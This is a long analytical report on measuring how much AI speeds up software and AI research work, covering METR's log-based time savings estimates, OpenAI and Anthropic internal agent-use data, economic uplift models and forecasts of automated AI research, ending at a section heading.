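Both answers are correct, because "half the day" means half of a day with AI in METR's calculation and half of a day without AI in the other. METR's researcher produces four times as much code as before, which would take 16 hours of a 20-hour effort without AI. The researcher with the fixed workload produces the same code as before and has three hours left over. In the terms used for self-reports, 2.5x is the uplift on new tasks and 1.6x is the uplift on old tasks.

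If coding becomes 10x faster, METR's calculation gives 5.5x, while assuming a fixed workload gives 1.8x. With a fixed workload, the result can't exceed 2x however fast coding becomes, because meetings still take half of the original workday.

Logs tend to give the larger number because they record how many hours people spend with AI now. Calculating the smaller number requires knowing how people divided their time before they had AI, which a coding agent's logs don't contain.

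### From Claude conversations to the whole economy

In November 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic applied a similar method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that people finished them in 80% less time. The estimated saving ranged from about 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

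This is weaker evidence than METR's because Claude estimated the time with AI as well as the time without it, judging from the text how long the user had spent reading, thinking and typing. It couldn't see any work done after the conversation, such as checking facts or rewriting the draft. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that their figures are therefore probably too high, and that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings. They also reworded the question about no-AI time and got nearly the same answers, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that Claude's estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate.

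Anthropic's January report (Anthropic, 2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations from November 2025. The average task would have taken 3.1 hours without AI and took 15 minutes with it, which is about 12 times faster. However, Claude judged only 67% of the conversations successful. If people did the other 33% by hand, the average task would take 15 minutes plus 33% of 186 minutes, or about 76 minutes, and the speedup would be 2.4x. That is probably too pessimistic, because a failed conversation can still leave something useful. Also, 19% of the conversations were for coursework and 35% were personal, so they replaced no paid labor.

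Tamkin and McCrory used the 80% to estimate the effect on the US economy with Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one task raises total output by the gain multiplied by the task's share of total costs. Adding these products across all tasks gives the effect on the whole economy, without a detailed model of how tasks depend on each other.

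For the list of tasks they used O*NET, a US database that describes what people in each occupation do. Claude estimated how workers divide their time among these tasks, and wages determined how much each occupation counted. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations got no gain. METR summarizes the calculation in one line. Claude is regularly used for about 11% of the work, weighted by wages, and makes it five times as fast:

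0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

Spread over ten years, this is about 1.8% a year, which would double recent US productivity growth. The estimate assumes that every employer adopts AI within the decade and that the models never improve. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a summary on a company blog, reports that Anthropic later lowered the figure to about 1.0 percentage points to account for tasks that Claude fails.

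The logarithmic formula is exact for large gains only if each task keeps its share of total spending as it gets cheaper. Here, that means people do five times as much of the work that AI speeds up. If they did the same amount of that work as before, they would save 80% of the time on tasks that take up 11% of working hours, or 8.8% of all working time. Output per hour would then rise by about 10% in total instead of about 19%.

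METR has a different objection, which applies even if people keep their spending shares constant. An O*NET task is a group of tasks, and Tamkin and McCrory apply the speedup on the ones people give Claude to the whole group. For example, one entry for translators covers translating all kinds of written material, from news reports to legal documents. Claude may make translation five times as fast for the paragraphs people give it, but people give it the paragraphs it handles well. They may also take on more of these and fewer of the others, so the share of time they spend on translation as a whole hardly changes.

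Suppose a translator used to spend ten hours a week on translation, and AI speeds up two of those hours fivefold and the other eight not at all. The old work now takes 8.4 hours, so the speedup for the group is 1.19x. If every group were like this one, the calculation would give 0.11 × ln 1.19 ≈ 0.019 instead of 0.177, about a ninth of Anthropic's estimate. The translator's numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. METR argues that if people shift far enough toward the tasks AI does best, the logs can show an enormous speedup even when there is almost no gain in value. Claude's logs can't show how large the gain is because they don't include the translations people still do by hand.

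### Trends in the size of tasks

Logs are better for measuring change over time, because a constant error cancels out of the comparison. If a model always overestimates the no-AI time by a factor of two, its estimate of growth will still be correct.

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long one experienced engineer without AI would need for each of 7,524 merged pull requests, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each working day. Epoch had no record of how long the contributors worked, so it couldn't calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it counted the days on which one person's output would have taken at least 24 hours without AI, more than anyone could work in a day.

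| Quarter | Working days in the data | Output of at least 12 hours | Output of at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch's headline comparison is the rise from 2% to 8%, but the 2% is only two days out of 101. The rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% is based on much more data. It happened while outside developers were also producing much more code with agents.

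The level of the estimates is less certain than their trend. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were 2.5 times shorter than the estimates, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would take under ten, a long but ordinary workday. The trend could also be partly an artifact, because Epoch asked the models how long it would take to write "the exact code change that was merged". If AI now writes longer code for the same purpose, the estimated hours rise even if the software does no more than before. Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

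People also give agents larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working with them, used a small model to estimate how long requests to Codex from a random sample of individual users would take without AI. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

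These figures describe requests, and the study did not measure how many of them the agent completed. The share of users with at least one large request also grows when people use Codex more. If one request in 200 is an eight-hour task, someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 5% chance of sending such a task, and someone who sends fifty has about a 22% chance. Heavier use may therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not a twelvefold increase by itself.

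Johnston and colleagues checked the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This shows that the model can tell easy puzzles from hard ones, but self-contained puzzles are a poor test of whether it can recognize a full day of work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured the size of tasks in money instead of hours. It used a model to estimate what the work in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions would cost on a freelance marketplace, and calibrated the estimates against real job postings. The average value rose by 27% from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses the dollar amounts only to compare sessions, because the match between a session and a job posting is loose and freelance prices differ from salaries. The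 amounts also include work that nobody would have paid for.

### The real mix of work

Logs contain work that developers would not think of submitting to a trial. In the Claude Code sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing together doubled to about 20%. A trial of only bug fixes would have covered a shrinking part of what people do with the tool.

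The sessions still leave out a substantial share of Claude Code's use, because Anthropic excluded runs inside automated systems with no person taking part. The mix of work in the logs also covers only work done with AI, so we can't tell from it how much of a person's week that work fills.

### Several agents at once

Logs also show how many agents a person runs at once, which METR's trials could not measure well. Among METR's seven staff, those who ran more agents at once had higher time savings factors. Person A often had more than ten terminal windows open, wrote detailed plans in advance and let some agents work alone for one to three hours or more. With seven people, we can't tell whether running more agents caused the higher factors. The additional tasks may also have been less valuable, since people usually start with the most important ones.

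In the week before June 11, 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's own staff. A trial that times one task at a time may therefore describe most users fairly well but miss much of the gain for the people who use agents most.

Running more agents also makes the logs harder to interpret, because someone has to read what the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. It also reports that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but that even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. METR's method counts reading time only in windows when the person also typed something. As people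 run more agents, either more of their reading goes uncounted or they read less of the output, and both make the time savings factor look larger.

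## How much faster is research inside AI companies?

METR analyzed the logs of seven people, but AI companies have records for their whole research staff, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish some of this data. Most of the published figures count activity, such as agent spending, agent hours and lines of code. To estimate AI's effect on the pace of AI progress from these figures, an analyst first has to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total effective output. The R&D speedup, the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress, is usually smaller because progress also depends on computing power. The evidence suggests a researcher uplift at Anthropic of very roughly 2x to 3x and an R&D speedup of 1.5x to 2x, but both ranges depend on disputed assumptions.

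### Agent use at OpenAI

The median OpenAI researcher hardly used coding agents in February 2026. Willison describes a chart from OpenAI's September report in which the median rises to about $50 of inference a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. By October it was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Spending therefore quadrupled in about two months, doubling about every month, which is the rate Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

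Spending can rise because agents do more work or because the newest model costs more per token. Willison suspects that the steep rise in late July began when OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, so higher prices may explain part of it. But Johnston and colleagues found that the amount of work grew too, with the median researcher generating more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

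At public prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents now cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Anthropic's collaborators paid human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the agents would cost twice as much as the researcher, up from half as much in August. OpenAI's true ratio is probably lower, because its researchers are likely to earn more than $150 an hour and running a model normally costs less than its public price. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026).

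None of this shows how much labor the agents replaced. Researchers who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to stop an agent whose work is worth less than it costs.

Agent hours have the same weakness. They measure running time, so an agent that makes no progress for four hours still adds half a workday to the total. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. In mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, and in October for an average of 5.7 per researcher. A single agent that never stops accounts for three workdays a day, so the October figure is equivalent to about two agents per researcher running around the clock. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nonetheless describes the August figure as more than three days of research output for every human day.

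OpenAI also posed a hypothetical trade to 101 people. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, agents multiply each person's contribution by 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67x, so each researcher's agents add about two-thirds of a colleague. Dividing that by 5.7 agent-workdays makes an agent's workday worth roughly one hour of a colleague's time.

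This conversion is rough because it combines a median answer with an average running time, and people may answer differently when they don't actually have to lose four colleagues. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's staff value an agent's hour at far less than a person's.

### How often agents finish research tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI described the method in September. An AI classifier reads the records of each session, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures, as The Rundown AI reports them, count only tasks that the agent completed without anyone stepping in:

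| Time a person would need | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents had a higher success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on two- to four-hour tasks in March. But these rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't show that agents can do 46% of all research tasks of that length. Whether a 46% success rate saves labor also depends on how long researchers spend writing instructions and checking the work, as in the formula for full task cost.

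Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves models to users. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore raise the overall success rate even if agents don't improve. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the success rates stayed the same, increasing the share of training-run checks from 20% to 40% would raise overall success from 36% to 47%.

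The mix did change in this direction. In January, research and infrastructure code dominated agent use, and by August OpenAI saw notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. But for the changing mix alone to explain the rise from 23% to 46% in the two-task example, researchers would have had to delegate almost no monitoring in March and about 39% in October. Better models probably explain most of the rise, but OpenAI has not separated their effect from that of the changing mix.

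Some kinds of research work have hardly moved to agents. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the tokens agents produced in August. In OpenAI's interviews for the November report, staff criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

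One OpenAI observation comes close to measuring replaced labor. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took them over.

Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. If computing power per researcher doubles and each experiment needs as much as before, researchers can run twice as many experiments without help from AI. OpenAI did not say how much computing power per researcher grew, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from agents.

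### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives earlier figures from the same series: 2.5x in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026. The 8x figure is based on total code divided by the number of active contributors, so it doesn't describe the median contributor.

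In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a median gain of 4x in their own output. Technical workers surveyed by METR at about the same time estimated gains of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in value. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of model use, from Anthropic's February risk report, and considered its results weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording, the coarse answer options and the difficulty people have in judging their own speedup. That last difficulty also applies to the 4x estimate.

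Anthropic's official estimate was much lower. In April it wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of the company's progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering and less in research judgment. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things (the volume of code, each person's output and the company's progress).

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research is done by AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned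 it a level from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works alone).

By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached level 5.

The index weights tasks by human working time. If those weights reflect the time people needed before AI, then removing all human time from the 26% of work that Claude leads, with the rest unchanged, would cut the total to 74%, a speedup of 1.35x. The real contribution of this part is smaller because supervision takes time. Most of any larger gain must come from work that people and Claude do together. This was even more true in March, when staff reported 4x and Claude led hardly any of the work.

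### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa uses the 8x to estimate researcher uplift, by which he means the gain from having every researcher work that many times faster at everything. The simplest version of the model assumes that research needs code and other work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and METR used the same form for the engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Its convenient property is that the best division of time doesn't change when one kind of work gets faster. Researchers who spent half their time coding still do so, and they do as much other work as before. If AI doesn't speed up the other work, then:

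researcher uplift = (growth in code)^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

An eightfold increase in code thus makes a researcher a little less than three times as productive, because the other half of the work hasn't grown.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he admits substantial uncertainty. The uplift is 1.87x if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI and 4.29x if they spent 70%. It exceeds 2x only if coding took more than a third of their time.

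### Why substitution barely matters

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how easily code can replace other work, but nobody knows whether it fits AI research. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution, the measure that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software development. In the formulas, σ is the elasticity and g is the speed multiplier on coding:

researcher uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

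growth in code = g^σ ÷ (researcher uplift)^(σ − 1)

The growth in code is known to be 8. For any σ, the two equations then determine g and the researcher uplift. With β at 0.5, Kwa finds:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed multiplier on coding | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
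| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it and spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees nearly half their day for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend almost all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

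The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. For small departures from Cobb-Douglas, the effect of the elasticity on the estimate is proportional to:

−ln M + (ln M)² ÷ 2

The expression is zero when M, the growth in code, is e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's 8x growth happens to be close to that. If code output had grown 20-fold, raising the elasticity by 0.1 would raise the estimated uplift by about 4%, compared with 0.2% at 8x. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

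Kwa also uses the table to rule out very low elasticities. He finds it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25, but theirs describes how AI's output and human effort combine in software development, not how code and other work combine in research. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take 1.5% of researchers' time.

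Those two numbers are implausible. Kwa concludes that the elasticity in research must be higher, but a skeptic could conclude that it is low and that researchers produce far more code than is useful. If the elasticity is 0.25 and researchers do only as much other work as before, eight times the code raises their output by just 26%. The 2.83x estimate therefore depends on researchers spending the time AI saves where it is most useful. Records of how Anthropic's researchers divide their day would help settle this.

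### How the uplift could be below 2x

The calculation so far treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts that can't easily replace each other. If researchers spent half their coding time on low-stakes code before AI, the 8x implies a speedup of 22.6x on that half and 2.8x on the other, and a researcher uplift of 2.49x. Across the splits Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x.

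The estimate would fall further if AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers added more lines to a project when they could use AI. Among the ten developers with usable data for both kinds of task, the ratio of lines added with AI to lines added without it was between 1.22 and 2.57, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is also 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, useful code grew 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. The version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

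Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models didn't seem much wordier than older ones, so most of the later rise from 2.5x to 8x must have another cause. This argument relies on impressions of the models, and researchers who no longer have time to read the code may not notice that it is getting longer.

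Some of the new code may also be barely useful, which is the problem of Cadillac tasks. People at METR have used agents to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless, because someone who spends an hour to get code that would have taken 25 hours by hand must value it at one hour of ordinary work or more, which is at least 4% of the time it would have taken by hand. But if five of every eight lines are worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the value of the code rose only 3.5-fold, and the uplift is 1.87x.

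Researchers may also use their time poorly. Kwa's model assumes they divide it in the way that most advances research, but they may code with agents too much because it can be fun or because their company encourages it. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have much more practice, but some of them may still overuse it. The count also includes everyone who merges code, so some of the 8x is probably code for customer products, which does little for research.

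Kwa thinks an uplift below 2x is unlikely, because one or more of these causes would need to have a large effect, and AI would need to help little with other work. His central estimate is about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, finds a 2x uplift plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, useful code grew only about 2.7-fold, and the formula gives an uplift of 1.6x.

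The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### From researcher uplift to R&D speedup

To account for the limited computing power that researchers share, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

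To isolate AI's effect, we hold computing power constant, so the second factor is 1. A researcher uplift of 2.83x then gives an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. The same formula turns each of the earlier assumptions into a pace of progress:

| Assumption about Anthropic's code | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|
| All of the eightfold growth counts | 2.83x | 1.77x |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 2.09x | 1.50x |
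| Coding took only a third of researchers' time before AI | 2x | 1.46x |
| Five of every eight lines are worth a tenth as much | 1.87x | 1.41x |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless | 1.63x | 1.31x |

The formula explains how Anthropic could produce eight times as much code without doubling its overall pace, which would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. It also suggests that the March poll's estimate was too high. If staff had produced four times as much, the pace would already have been 2.14 times the old one, which contradicts what Anthropic wrote a month later.

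Computing power has also been growing, which speeds up progress regardless of what AI does for researchers. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by itself raises the pace by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6x. If computing power grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5x, progress would be about five times as fast, but a company that counts only AI's contribution would report a speedup of 2x.

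### The case against fixed exponents

The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 imply that a 1% increase in researchers' output raises the pace by 0.55%, however much output they already have. This may be roughly right for small changes, but it's doubtful for large ones. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks. It also expects that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear. In that case, the exponent on labor should fall as AI provides more labor.

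The table compares fixed exponents with two alternatives that start from the same weights, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power. An elasticity of 0.5 means labor is a poor substitute for computing power, and an elasticity of 2 means it is a good one. Both values are illustrative.

| Researcher uplift | Elasticity 0.5 | Fixed exponents | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83x | 1.55x | 1.77x | 1.89x |
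| 10x | 1.98x | 3.55x | 4.79x |
| 100x | 2.20x | 12.6x | 35.4x |

The three versions give similar results at today's uplift, so fixed exponents are a reasonable approximation for 2026. At 100x uplift, the results are very different. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor can never raise the pace above 2.22 times the old pace without more computing power. The three versions are hard to tell apart with today's data because the gap between 1.55x and 1.89x is smaller than the uncertainty in the researcher uplift itself.

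This August, security restrictions cut the chips OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline. This is a little evidence that computing power limits research, since researchers evidently had other experiments that could use the chips, but it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

Agents also use computing power, so the amount available for experiments isn't constant when researchers adopt them. If agents took 20% of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, the second factor in Greenblatt's formula would be 0.8^0.45, or 0.90, and the speedup would fall from 1.77x to 1.60x. But agents can also save computing power. An agent that notices a failing training run overnight frees chips that would have been idle or wasted until someone woke up. Neither effect appears in an estimate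 based on lines of code.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. Anthropic's own estimates of this rose during 2026. In August it judged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than 2x. Its central estimate, which it left out of the public report, was slightly under 2x, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97x. Later model documentation gave estimates of at least 1.5x and then about 1.7x, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

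METR then studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people working from mid-August to the end of October. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x.

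Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR judges overall that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

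This is the pace of progress from all causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace from 1x to about 1.72x. Running Greenblatt's formula backward gives a researcher uplift of about 2.7x, close to Kwa's 2.5x from lines of code. The two estimates use different data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but METR's range of 1.3x to 3x converts to an uplift of 1.5x to 5.7x, which is wide enough that they could easily have agreed by chance.

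METR's estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, which by Greenblatt's formula corresponds to a researcher uplift of 1.3x to 1.6x. The surprise came partly because outsiders didn't have data on Anthropic's internal models. From the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The faster trend is clear only when the internal models are included.

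Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, on which agents do best. If AI speeds up research with unclear goals less than it speeds up research that raises benchmark scores, Anthropic's overall progress has accelerated by less than 1.9x.

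## Which study designs would improve forecasts of automated AI research?

Five days after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI progress might speed up, sharply revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. METR's estimate implies that AI would speed up progress by 1.7x by November, which the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance.

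The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts also moved a lot. A new version of its model in December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because of changes to the modeling rather than new data. By April 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move this easily rest on few measurements, so a good study can be very useful.

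### What the forecasting models need

*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) models the automation of AI research in stages. AI first becomes able to do all of a company's coding, a milestone called Automated Coder. It then improves its research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. At that point, called Superhuman AI Researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers. Automating the coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but computing power still limits how many a company can run.

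The model originally estimated when the Automated Coder milestone would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to do before it can replace a company's programmers. The forecast also depends heavily on a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Kwa, changing that parameter alone could move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated, which leaves little room to measure longer time horizons.

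Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added another input, which they prefer. It is coding uplift, the speed multiplier that AI gives a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the gain above 1x grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = D × log₂[(T − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

U is the coding uplift today, T is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and D is the time in which U − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were 2x for U, 20x for T and five months for D. They give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. Other values of U and D give these dates:

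| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 3x | 5 months | December 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | early 2030 |

If the true gain is half the estimate, the forecast date is later by one doubling time, or five months, but if the doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait doubles. The trend in uplift therefore matters more than its level, but the evidence for the trend is weak. Uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, lengthens this to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose five partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower. The surveys still give the right doubling time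 if staff always exaggerate their gain by the same factor, but they give one that is too short if staff exaggerate more each year, for example because they do more Cadillac tasks.

Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't treat coding separately. Instead, it follows f, the share of all AI research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that people do only the rest:

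uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Kwa put f, the automated share of the work, between 25% and 50% in January 2026, an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software efficiency grow. Raising it from 50% to 73%, an uplift of 3.7x, requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much of the two combined. At the model's starting growth rate of about 13x a year, that would take seven to 20 months. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. That date depends most on how steep the curve is and how quickly further software improvements get harder to find.

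Neither model uses the trend in full task cost as an input, though both make assumptions about it. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, the supply of AI labor never limits research. Kokotajlo set T at 20x rather than the 32x in the full model because AI may do coding tasks less efficiently than people. If review and failed attempts keep the hardest tasks expensive, companies will hand them to AI later than either model predicts.

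### From coding speed to the pace of progress

Three more inputs connect faster coding to faster progress. One is the share of research time that coding took before AI. If AI tripled coding speed and sped up nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for Anthropic would give a researcher uplift of 1.39x with a 30% coding share and 2.16x with a 70% share. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor, the R&D speedups would be 1.20x and 1.53x. Records of how researchers spent their time before AI would narrow that range without an experiment.

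Forecasts also depend on how well other work can substitute for coding, which matters little today but will matter much more as coding gets faster. If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now three times as fast, researcher uplift is 1.73x under Cobb-Douglas and 1.5x if other work can't substitute for coding at all. If coding becomes 20 times as fast, the uplifts are 4.5x and 1.9x. Kwa's model assumes no substitution between tasks, and the AI Futures Model allows a little, with an elasticity of about one-third. These assumptions are hard to distinguish in a trial of today's tools.

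The last is the weight of labor relative to computing power. The table shows the R&D speedup for three values of researcher uplift. The middle row uses Greenblatt's exponent, and the other two rows use illustrative values.

| Labor exponent | Uplift 1.2x | Uplift 2x | Uplift 2.83x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.07x | 1.27x | 1.44x |
| 0.55 | 1.11x | 1.46x | 1.77x |
| 0.75 | 1.15x | 1.68x | 2.18x |

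The exponent makes almost no difference at an uplift of 1.2x, because AI adds little labor, but at 2.83x it matters as much as a large error in the uplift itself. Forecasters now need better evidence on computing power about as much as they need another trial of coding tools, and trials of individual developers cannot provide that evidence.

### More data or less bias

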